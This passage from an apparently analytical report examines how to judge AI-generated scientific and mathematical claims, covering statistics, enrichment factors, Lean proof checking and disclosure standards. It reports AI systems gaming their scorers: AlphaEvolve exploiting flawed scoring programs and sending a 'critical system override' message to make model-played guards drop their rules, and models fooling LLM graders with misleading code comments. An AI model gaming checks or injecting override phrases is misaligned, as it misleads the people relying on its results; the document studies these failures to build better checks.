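Zhang correctly rejected the rule under the conditions set in advance. But six months is a short test, and a single holdout can reject a rule that works. Luck typically moves a six-month score up or down by about 1.4, so a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 would score 0.26 or less about 11% of the time.

The correction can't detect when a strategy uses data that wouldn't be available at the time of the bet. Zhang cites an experiment in which a researcher named Gençay deliberately gave a strategy access to future prices. The strategy achieved a Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed the deflated test, since no plausible number of trials could produce such a score by luck. Zhang also tested 138 ideas for betting on the price of bitcoin, and the only one that passed accidentally used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict.

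The number of separate searches also matters. Two of Zhang's roughly two dozen searches produced findings that survived. If each search had a 5% chance of producing a false finding, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least two false findings. But the evidence for one of the two is much stronger than this calculation implies. Shares with more of their trading away from public exchanges tended to have lower returns afterwards, and tests of this gave *t*-values between −3.1 and −5.8. The weakest has a *p*-value of about 0.002, which is still just under 5% when multiplied by 24 to account for the number of searches, and the strongest would stay under 5% even after correcting for millions of tests.

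### Comparing the hit rate with a baseline

These corrections help to decide whether a result is real. To judge whether the AI system was good at finding it, readers need to know how well somebody would have done without the system. The enrichment factor, a measure that chemists use when they screen for drugs, gives this directly:

enrichment factor = system's hit rate ÷ hit rate of random or standard search

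If 30 of a system's 100 suggested compounds work, and 2 of 100 compounds picked at random do, the enrichment factor, which is the ratio of the two hit rates, is 15. Both groups should come from the same collection and go through the same test, ideally run by people who don't know which group a compound came from. The random group also needs to be large enough to give a reliable hit rate. With two hits in 100, the true random rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%, so the enrichment factor could be as low as 4 or higher than 100.

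The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Almost any chemist can beat random selection by leaving out obviously unsuitable compounds. If the standard method finds 25 hits in 100 compounds, a system that finds 30 has an enrichment factor of only 1.2 over that method. The maximum enrichment factor also depends on how easy the problem is. If half of all candidates work, even a perfect system can't exceed 2 relative to random selection.

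The difficulty of a search depends on how rare good candidates are and how much testing one reveals about the others, not just on the number of candidates. If one candidate in ten works, random search will need about ten tries on average, whether there are a thousand candidates or a billion. Twenty settings that can each be on or off give more than a million combinations, but if the settings don't affect each other, a researcher can find the best combination by testing each setting separately.

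A large number of candidates also isn't evidence of skill, because software can generate them with very little effort. The best-known example is GNoME, a system that searches for stable crystals. Google DeepMind announced it in November 2023 under the headline "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning" and compared the output to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, reports that GNoME generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network filtered them, and quantum-mechanical calculations then identified 2.2 million structures as stable compared with previously known materials. When the researchers also compared the new structures with each other, many were less stable than others in the set, which left 381,000. Other laboratories had independently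 made 736 of GNoME's structures.

Nobody had tried to make most of the 381,000 predicted structures, so dividing 736 by 381,000 to get 0.2% does not give the share of predictions that were correct. The paper also reports that more than 80% of the structures the final system selected passed the stability calculation, compared with about 1% in earlier work. This roughly 80-fold enrichment is a much better measure of GNoME's performance than the 2.2 million figure. But the earlier work used different candidates, and passing meant only that a calculation predicted stability.

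In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that make them impractical. They also objected to calling compounds with no demonstrated use "materials". The enrichment factor would probably be much lower if a hit had to be a compound that somebody could make and would want, although their criticism doesn't show that the stability calculations were wrong.

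#### A 2026 study with baselines

Du and Chung compared their multi-agent system, Station, with Codex and with AI Scientist-v2, an earlier automated research system, which they ran with three models. The table gives the share of each published paper's findings that Station and its best rival rediscovered.

| Research question | Station | Best rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do game-playing agents form plans? | 75.8% | 19.2% | 3.9 |
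| Do language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 37.0% | 1.9 |
| How do recurrent networks remember the order of events? | 41.9% | 11.1% | 3.8 |

Picking the best of four rivals on each question favours the rivals, because some of them will have been lucky. The ratios are therefore, if anything, too low.

These ratios, however, measure the share of known findings that Station recovered. They aren't enrichment factors, because they leave out how many of its other findings were wrong or trivial. A system could improve this score by reporting more claims. Du and Chung also note that agents spent much effort on directions that human researchers would consider uninteresting. Somebody would have to grade every claim in the reports to calculate a hit rate.

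The more exploratory part of the study was careful, but it still involved selecting results. Station investigated two further questions that had no published paper to compare with. The researchers looked through the output for potentially interesting findings, validated the promising ones, and reported those that were new or matched other recent work. This is a sensible way to use such a system, but readers can't tell how often Station produces something worth reporting without knowing how many findings the researchers looked at. All the agents' conversations are public, so an outsider could count the findings.

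### Asking agents to attack their own findings

Because analyses are now easy to run, Fa and Culjak propose treating a claim as a hypothesis until experiments confirm it. They say researchers who use agents to make a claim from existing data should also use agents to try to disprove it, and publish the attempts. The agents would propose other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose an error. Journals would require a package that lets reviewers rerun the analysis, and reviewers would have their own agents try to disprove the main claim.

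Fa and Culjak argue that AI agents make it much easier for researchers to try to refute their own findings. Researchers have always known they should do this, but each extra check took time that could go into the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce a serious objection just as easily, which leaves researchers little excuse for not looking for one. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, an existing system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and controls the overall rate of false positives. In a comparison, POPPER judged hypotheses about as well as biologists with doctorates and took much less time.

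Their own experiment shows a weakness in the proposal. The agent that looked for no correlation found an analysis that showed none, partly because its estimate was less precise. An attacking agent could do the same to a true finding by leaving out enough people or adding enough adjustments. An attack should count only if its result contradicts the original estimate, which a large *p*-value alone doesn't do. The attacker's choices need the same scrutiny as the original researcher's, including a record of how many attacks failed.

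More analysis of the same data also can't correct a flaw in how they were collected. For example, people with depression may spend less time outdoors and so make less vitamin D. A survey that measures each person once can't establish whether the depression or the low vitamin D came first, however many agents analyze it. Fa and Culjak accept this and want agents to design new experiments as well.

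Some researchers would object that they can explore freely, without recording failed analyses or registering anything in advance, provided that fresh data confirm the result. This is correct for a single finding. If a researcher tests one hypothesis on new data with a fixed method, the chance of a false positive is 5% whether the hypothesis came from one earlier analysis or a million.

The objection is weaker when several findings go forward. Of 1,000 worthless hypotheses, about 50 will pass a first test at 5%. If all 50 are tested the same way on fresh data, at least one will pass again 92% of the time. Researchers therefore have to report how many candidates they took to the second test and correct for that number. Zhang does this by allowing at most three rules into validation and dividing the 5% threshold by the number of rules. The number of candidates is much easier to record than every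 analysis an agent tried.

The data must also be new to the model. Li and colleagues, cited by Zhang, argue that a language model tested on old market data may have been trained on text about what happened next. A researcher could withhold the last two years of prices and still have a model that learned about them in training. The safest data come from after the model's training ended or from a new experiment.

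Zhang's other surviving finding is the kind that most needs confirmation, because it isn't the hypothesis registered for the search and it concerns rare days. The registered hypothesis was that a share that moves sharply on its own will keep moving in the same direction. The data didn't support this, but they did show that the day's biggest losers tended to recover after market-wide crashes. This finding met all the conditions, but the next few crashes will be better evidence for or against it than any further analysis of the old ones.

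With these conditions, the objection is a good reason not to demand preregistration of exploratory work presented as exploratory. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes such a project by OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. The project used 1,946 agents to turn existing data on mouse brains into suggestions for laboratory tests. Experts rated a sample of the agents' reports without knowing their source. Such ratings can show that the suggestions are plausible, but not that they are true. If the laboratories test some of the suggestions alongside an equal number of randomly chosen candidates and publish both sets of results, readers will have an enrichment factor as well as any individual discoveries.

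## How the result was checked

Laboratory tests and other checks differ greatly in how often they accept false results, and even a small error rate can matter when a system produces thousands of candidates.

### Checkers from strongest to weakest

Ding and colleagues rank checkers in eight tiers, based on whether passing the check guarantees that a claim is true and how easily a system could pass without being right. The table shows five of the tiers.

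| Checker | Tier | What passing establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | 1 | The formal statement follows from its axioms | Whether the statement means what the paper says, and whether it is new |
| Executable test | 2 | The program works on the inputs tested | Other inputs, and why it works |
| Physical experiment or simulator | 3 | This sample or simulation gave this measurement | The explanation, and anything nobody measured |
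| Expert reading | 6 | A specialist found no error | Whatever the specialist didn't see |
| Model's opinion | 8 | A model rated the answer highly | Whether the answer is correct |

The other tiers are citations (4), proxy scores such as ratings from a model trained to predict quality (5), and agreement between agents (7). A citation lets readers trace a statement to a source, but the source may not support the conclusion. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue that this tracing is now the main work of checking an AI-written report, because a system can produce a fluent report in minutes.

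The order reflects how hard it is for a false result to pass each check, not how useful the check is. A test program ranks above a physical experiment, but only an experiment can show that a new catalyst works. Experiments can also mislead. Researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether the compounds had been correctly identified.

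The value of expert reading depends on what the expert can see. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which people gave a programming agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the faults were in code that the people couldn't see. It began making progress again once the feedback drew on the code itself.

A model's opinion is the weakest check on a result. The paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reports that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded them. The problem gets worse if a system keeps only the drafts that its own reviewing model scores highly, because this selects for high scores whether or not the drafts are correct.

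One announcement may need several checkers. Suppose an agent decides where to point a telescope and then explains the light the telescope recorded. Follow-up observations can show whether the target was worth observing, but they don't test the explanation. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked part of a result often lends credibility to parts that nobody checked.

### False acceptances in a large search

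Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones. It will accept 19 right candidates (20 × 0.95) and 49 wrong ones (980 × 0.05), so only 28% of the accepted candidates are right. If the checker instead accepts just 0.1% of wrong candidates, it will accept about one wrong candidate on average, and 95% of the accepted candidates will be right.

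In general, let *r* be the share of candidates that are right, *s* the share of right candidates that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Then

share of accepted candidates that are right = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, so a larger search doesn't lower the share if the extra candidates are as good as the earlier ones. They are often worse, because the problem has few right answers or because the system tries its best ideas first. The table shows both cases.

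| Candidates | Right | Wrong ones accepted | True acceptances | False acceptances | Share of accepted that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 1,900 | 98 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |

The danger of false acceptance is greatest on a problem the system can't solve, because every accepted solution is then wrong. If the check wrongly accepts 0.1% of incorrect solutions, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one accepted "solution".

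Real checkers can be much worse than this. In Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems, the agent Aletheia's own check accepted at least 137 wrong answers. Since 63 answers were technically correct, at most 637 were wrong, so the check accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers.

A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. In the original example, adding an independent checker with the same error rates would leave about 18 right candidates and two or three wrong ones. But if both checkers are copies of one model and miss the same errors, all 49 wrong candidates could pass again.

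### What Lean guarantees

Lean's kernel is the part of the program that checks each step of a proof. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof. But this guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the assumptions the proof uses.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. In everyday work, blue check marks beside a theorem show that Lean's kernel has accepted its proof. They can appear even if the theorem depends on an unproved lemma. Programmers mark the missing proof with the word "sorry", and Lean treats the lemma as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. A further command lists every axiom the theorem depends on. The list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms, since any other is an extra assumption.

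An extra axiom can be legitimate, for example when it stands for a published theorem that is too hard to formalize. Rute (2025), writing in a discussion among Lean users, accepts this in principle but warns that every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust". An announcement should therefore list any axioms beyond Lean's standard three and give the evidence for each.

#### Challenge files and the comparator

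The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones because the code may exploit quirks of the software. It recommends a tool called comparator for such proofs.

Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem and its definitions but leaves the proof blank. The AI system or its developer submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator processes the solution in an isolated environment so that the solution's code can't tamper with the check. It then checks that the two theorem statements and all the definitions they use match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written kernels.

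The challenge file makes an enormous proof much easier to assess. Readers can learn what Alpöge and Claude proved from the statement and its definitions, without reading the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis. The file is best written before the search starts, but a contributor to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive points out that a file extracted from a finished proof is still valuable because people can easily inspect the statement.

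Comparator can't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, showed this with Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He deliberately wrote a misleading version that replaced exact equality with a subtraction. For whole numbers, Lean's subtraction gives 0 whenever the true answer is negative. The primes 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for 20, because 6 − 20 came out as 0. The proof passed all six kernel checks. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and it was wrong for all but one.

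When a challenge leaves a definition blank, a person or another program must inspect what the solver filled in. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. A solver could fill in the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and Comparator would accept this.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that nobody has yet run such tests systematically on OpenAI's October release, less than half of which came with Lean code. For those results, "checked in Lean" is weaker evidence than it is for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement and proof the Lean community examined with several tools.

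#### Errors in Lean itself

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted it only because a bug allowed any statement to be proved. The bug could also get past comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An independent kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's developers as saying that they issued a fix within an hour of the report.

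Faults outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof appear correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a flaw in a function that cuts up text. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These bugs are a good reason to publish the Lean version and the kernels used, and to recheck important proofs after each fix, but not to dismiss formal proof altogether. A false theorem would pass only if its proof triggered a fault in every kernel that checked it, and rerunning the proof on corrected software would expose the error. Rerunning the proof wouldn't reveal a misstated theorem, so someone has to read the statement to check it.

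#### The written proof

Lean also doesn't check the paper that accompanies a formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its written proof. An AI model that translates an argument into Lean can change the argument until the code works, so the paper may contain a mistake that the code doesn't.

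This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem if its formal statement is right, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written argument. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, or adapt it to another equation, needs someone to have checked it too.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any standard computational problem. This rules out a program that always translates faithfully, but it doesn't prevent specialists from agreeing on what a particular theorem means. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that authors understand their papers in detail, however much software has checked them.

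### Searches that exploit the scoring program

The formula for false acceptances assumes that wrong candidates pass at a fixed rate, which isn't true when a system uses the checker's scores to guide its search. If a flaw in the checker gives one candidate an inflated score, the system will keep that candidate and produce more like it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The first problem attempted was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scoring program could only approximate the overlap, and AlphaEvolve eventually proposed highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the approximation failed on them. The researchers say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which are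 much easier to score accurately.

Another problem was to find how few triangles a network can contain for a given number of connections. Each network that AlphaEvolve proposed was plotted as a point on a chart, with the density of connections on one axis and the density of triangles on the other. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to make as small as possible. But the true lower limit is a curve that bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines did this, which made the measured area smaller.

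Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They replaced the straight lines with ones that can't pass below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer. On an open problem, they would have had no proven minimum to compare against, and a slightly inflated score could have looked like a new record.

The researchers tried to prevent similar exploits in other problems. In one about cylinders that must all touch each other, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

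The safest approach is to check the final answer with a separate program. If that check is exact, using a fast but imperfect scoring program during the search does little harm. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) takes this approach for a bound on how quickly the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size. The search uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Another program then converts the solution to exact fractions and recalculates the bound, rounding the remaining quantities only in directions that keep the bound valid.

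Some flaws are simple programming errors. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a long text a language model should drop from memory. One candidate was missing a few characters of code, so it dropped nothing. The scoring program didn't check how much text a candidate kept, so it accepted this one as valid. The researchers discarded that result and reported an earlier program instead.

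#### When a model does the scoring

A system has more ways to cheat when a language model checks its results. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle in which three cheap language models played guards, each with its own rules about lying. AlphaEvolve had to write questions that would reveal which door hid $110. It soon found a perfect logical strategy but earned only $83 on average, because the models misinterpreted the complicated questions. It earned the full $110 by breaking the rules of the puzzle, with a message telling the guard that a "critical system override" had suspended its instructions and that it must tell the truth.

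*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects similar cases. In one, a model wrote misleading comments in its code, and the model grading the code judged it by the comments instead of by what it did. In another, a search for prompts that would make a model misbehave found prompts that fooled the safety judge.

One proposed defence is a second agent that inspects every candidate that passes the test. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness called Vesper, in which such an agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the test. The harness excludes suspicious candidates from later rounds, so one inflated score can't dominate the search. This should catch obvious cheating, such as a program with the expected answers written into it. But the decision is still a model's judgment, and misleading comments in the code might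 fool the inspector too. Developers who use one should plant exploits and report how often it misses them.

### How experts judged Kosmos

Much of science cannot be checked exactly, so readers depend on experts. The study of Kosmos, a system that searches scientists' datasets for new findings, is useful because it measured how often experts agreed with different kinds of statement.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it runs for up to 12 hours. Its agents add their results to a shared store of information, which the system uses to choose the next tasks. Mitchener and colleagues report that an average run uses 166 data-analysis agents and 36 literature agents, which execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports and cites code or a paper for every statement.

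The researchers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Experts tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos cited, which made their check more independent than an ordinary reading of the report. The table gives the results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

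| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure of 79.4% overstates the accuracy of Kosmos's discoveries, because a discovery usually depends on a synthesis. If a finding combines two data analyses, one statement from the literature and one synthesis, and errors are independent, the chance that all four are accurate is about 35%. The synthesis figure is also imprecise because it is based on just 19 statements, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 80%.

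Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries, three of which reproduce earlier findings. In one, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled to a protective, torpor-like state. It concluded that the main change was in nucleotide metabolism, the processing of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion but hadn't published it when Kosmos ran. Another concerned how manufacturing conditions affect the efficiency of perovskite solar cells. The third finding was already published. Kosmos didn't open the paper during its run, but the paper may have been in the underlying models' training data.

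The mouse result is good evidence that Kosmos can analyse data as specialists do, because its estimates of how much the 15 leading chemicals had changed were almost identical to theirs. But both analyses used the same measurements, so the agreement isn't new evidence about mouse brains.

Kosmos also overinterpreted the data when it concluded that the mice were recycling nucleotides rather than making new ones. The dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish how quickly either process was running. The calculation was sound, but supporting the interpretation would have required a different experiment.

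An outside audit, *When AI Does Science* (2025), also found mixed results when it tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology against a baseline of randomly chosen genes. One gene Kosmos had picked, CDO1, held up well. Another hypothesis somewhat predicted patients' outcomes, but other genes appeared to predict them too. An expert who read only Kosmos's explanation could easily have found that hypothesis convincing, since its weakness became clear only in comparison with other genes.

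### What readers need to know about a checker

Whoever announces a discovery should publish the checker's error rate, how independent it was of the search, and how many candidates it rejected.

To measure the error rate, researchers can give the checker candidates they already know to be right or wrong. The wrong ones should resemble what the search produces, because a checker that rejects random nonsense may still accept a plausible mistake. To show with 95% confidence that a checker accepts fewer than 0.1% of wrong candidates, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 of them and find that it rejects every one. Few teams could have experts prepare that many wrong proofs or faulty analyses, so outside formal proof, claims of near-perfect accuracy need particular scrutiny.

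To judge whether the checker was independent, readers need to know whether the search used its scores, whether the agents could read or change its code, and whether it used the same model or data as the system that produced the candidates. If any of these is true, a separate check of the final result is much stronger evidence than another run of the original check.

The number of rejections helps readers estimate how many accepted candidates are right. If a checker accepts a share *a* of all candidates, the share that are right is

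*r* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the earlier example, the checker accepted 68 of 1,000 candidates. With *s* at 95% and *f* at 5%, the formula gives 2%, or 20 right candidates. If *f* were 6%, the estimate would fall to about nine. Readers can't make either calculation if an announcement mentions only the 68 acceptances.

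## Reporting standards and how far published claims meet them

Companies that announce discoveries mostly decide for themselves whether to publish figures such as the number of candidates a checker rejected. In September 2026 nine mathematicians wrote down what they think an AI company should publish with a new result. A week later OpenAI released hundreds of results and said it had drawn on their advice, so readers can compare the release with that advice.

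### What the advisory group recommends

The nine make up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. They include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, those members formed an independent group instead and invited the others to join. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

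Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that only the nine members take part in the group's conversations and that, apart from ordinary confidentiality, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. He also expects AI companies to use the group's statements for publicity. Jerome Buzzi, a mathematician who commented on the post, doubts that advice was needed, since the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards.

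AGMAI asked mathematicians what it would mean to release AI results responsibly and received over 600 replies. The question concerned one case, in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results but gave no details. According to AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with stronger views may have been more likely to reply, so this is weaker support than 600 replies might suggest.

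The group first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models, then gives advice for companies that continue. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, the group wants that person to publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. The detailed recommendations are for proofs that nobody understands yet.

For each of these results, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation. It should explain how it came to use AI on that problem. A company that releases many results together should also explain how it chose the problems and state how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve.

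AGMAI also wants companies to search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Results should go into a repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes. Proofs should come with a Lean version where possible, along with a challenge file. The group encourages companies to release the model's original, unedited output.

The group doesn't ask companies to report how many times they ran the model on each problem or to describe the harness. A company could follow all of the recommendations and still leave readers unable to tell whether a result came from one run or many.

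### OpenAI's October release

The table compares OpenAI's release of 6 October with the recommendations. It relies on OpenAI's announcement and on the description of the files that Leech and colleagues published four days later.

| Recommendation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Not met | OpenAI said it was important to continue |
| Name the model | Partly met | The announcement links "an internal frontier model" to the Navier–Stokes work but gives no name or version |
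| Publish the prompts | Partly met | Prompts for 10 of the 372 results |
| Summarise the reasoning | Partly met | Summaries for the same 10 |
| Give the time taken | Not met | The average of three Pro-hours measures compute, not elapsed time |
| Estimate the cost | Partly met | An average in Pro-hours, with no dollar figure |
| Explain how the company chose the problems | Not met | A total of about 4,000, without an account of where they came from |
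| Count comparable failures | Partly met | The total implies about 3,628 problems with no published result, but not how hard they were |
| Use a repository outside the company's control | Not met | OpenAI used its own GitHub page and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Record later changes | Met | A public history lists withdrawn and repaired proofs |
| Provide formal proofs | Partly met | 42% of results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI promised more |

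OpenAI released the results only a week after the recommendations, which is a fair excuse for some of these shortfalls. Nobody could have written Lean proofs for the remaining 216 or so results in that time. The missing prompts are harder to excuse. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, so the company needed to publish only a few hundred more prompts, which it must already have had. It could also have described in a page or two how it chose the problems.

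OpenAI rejected the request to stop, saying that it is working to release the model and that testing internal models on mathematics and science helps it develop tools for those fields. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians question whether they can build on the findings without access to the model. A company could do much of its testing on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, as in First Proof. That would measure the model without producing hundreds of papers for others to check, but it would be a poorer test of whether the model can solve problems that no one has been able to solve.

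OpenAI accurately states that it drew on the group's advice, but a reader could easily take this to mean that it followed the advice. Still, the October release was a clear improvement on the one in August, when OpenAI published ten results without disclosing how many problems it had tried.

The recommendations apply to other companies too. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, came without a figure for compute.

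### The Leiden Declaration

In June, mathematicians had agreed on a more general statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It sets out principles for researchers, professional bodies, governments and companies, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Much of it concerns authorship, copyright and ethics, and the part about methods is short.

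Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers. The section should cover language models, other machine learning, proof assistants and other mathematical software. The working group expects its form to evolve and doesn't specify its contents. The group also asks authors to give complete references to earlier results, provide formal proofs where feasible, and say when they can't trace the source of an idea.

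The group suggests that professional bodies could require authors who find results with automated tools to describe the central argument in human terms, verify it formally, check theory against computation, or get an outside review before submission. One reason for the extra scrutiny is that AI proofs are prone to errors that are hard to spot, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* explains.

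The declaration is much less specific than AGMAI's list. An author could write that they used Claude and Lean on a university computer, and leave out the prompts, the cost and the failures. The disclosure section is also part of a paper, but companies often announce results in blog posts. The working group objects to that practice and wants companies to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of each other.

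### Two audits of existing papers

Neither document measures what researchers already disclose. Ding and colleagues did this for AI research systems in their survey. They screened 125 candidate works, included 35 and read 26 in full, of which 24 described working systems. For each system, they recorded which stages of research it covers, how independently it works and how its developers evaluated it. They also recorded what the developers released, where people intervened, how novelty was checked, and whether the developers disclosed how they selected results.

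Developers had released code for 20 systems (83%). They had released the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only nine (38%). A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that they can be repeated, and a trace is a step-by-step log of a run. With the code alone, a reader can start a new run but can't see what happened in the original one.

A second person also coded the papers, and the two coders agreed less often about novelty checks, autonomy and the selection of results than about what the developers had released. The figures for code and traces are therefore more reliable than the survey's figure for novelty checks, which was also 38%. With only 24 systems, reclassifying two would change any of these rates by eight percentage points.

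Nine systems fed their own results into their next experiments without human involvement. Ding and colleagues concluded that seven only reran things mechanically. The developers of another claimed that the loop validated its results but offered no outside check. Only CAMEO, a materials system that predates language-model agents, had external validation inside the loop. Good record-keeping also predates those agents. Two decades ago, the Robot Scientist, an automated laboratory for yeast genetics, logged every hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form.

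The survey ends with a checklist for reviewers. Each item names a disclosure, the failure it would expose, and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. Without that minimum, an author could satisfy an item such as "novelty checked" with a single word.

The other audit looked at benchmarks, the standard tests that companies cite as evidence of a model's ability. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after they found two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on the same test, and couldn't explain the difference after an afternoon of reading.

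They scored twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of five fields.

| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version, tasks used and grading program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
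| Harness | Software, tools, prompt, stopping rule and exact computing environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | How the model generated answers, and runs per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of each kind, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers scored above zero for cost, and none fully specified the harness. Several named a software environment by a label that its owner can later reassign to a different version.

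The gap between the averages is less reliable. Leaving out the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, would lower the agent papers' average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, that the field pulls this average down. They also gave one older paper full marks for cost because it reported its training compute, but gave zero to an agent paper that also reported training compute. If both had received zero, the older papers' average would be 0.59.

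A single auditor scored each paper once, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the work as a pilot. They note that a paper with a low score may describe careful research. They found omissions but no false statements, and conclude that software should record this information automatically, because stricter reviewers can't recover what nobody wrote down.

### Whether logs help readers find mistakes

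Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether access to logs and code helps an auditor detect flaws in projects from two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They looked for four flaws and assembled 200 examples for each, half with the flaw and half without. An AI auditor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each example twice, first from the finished paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

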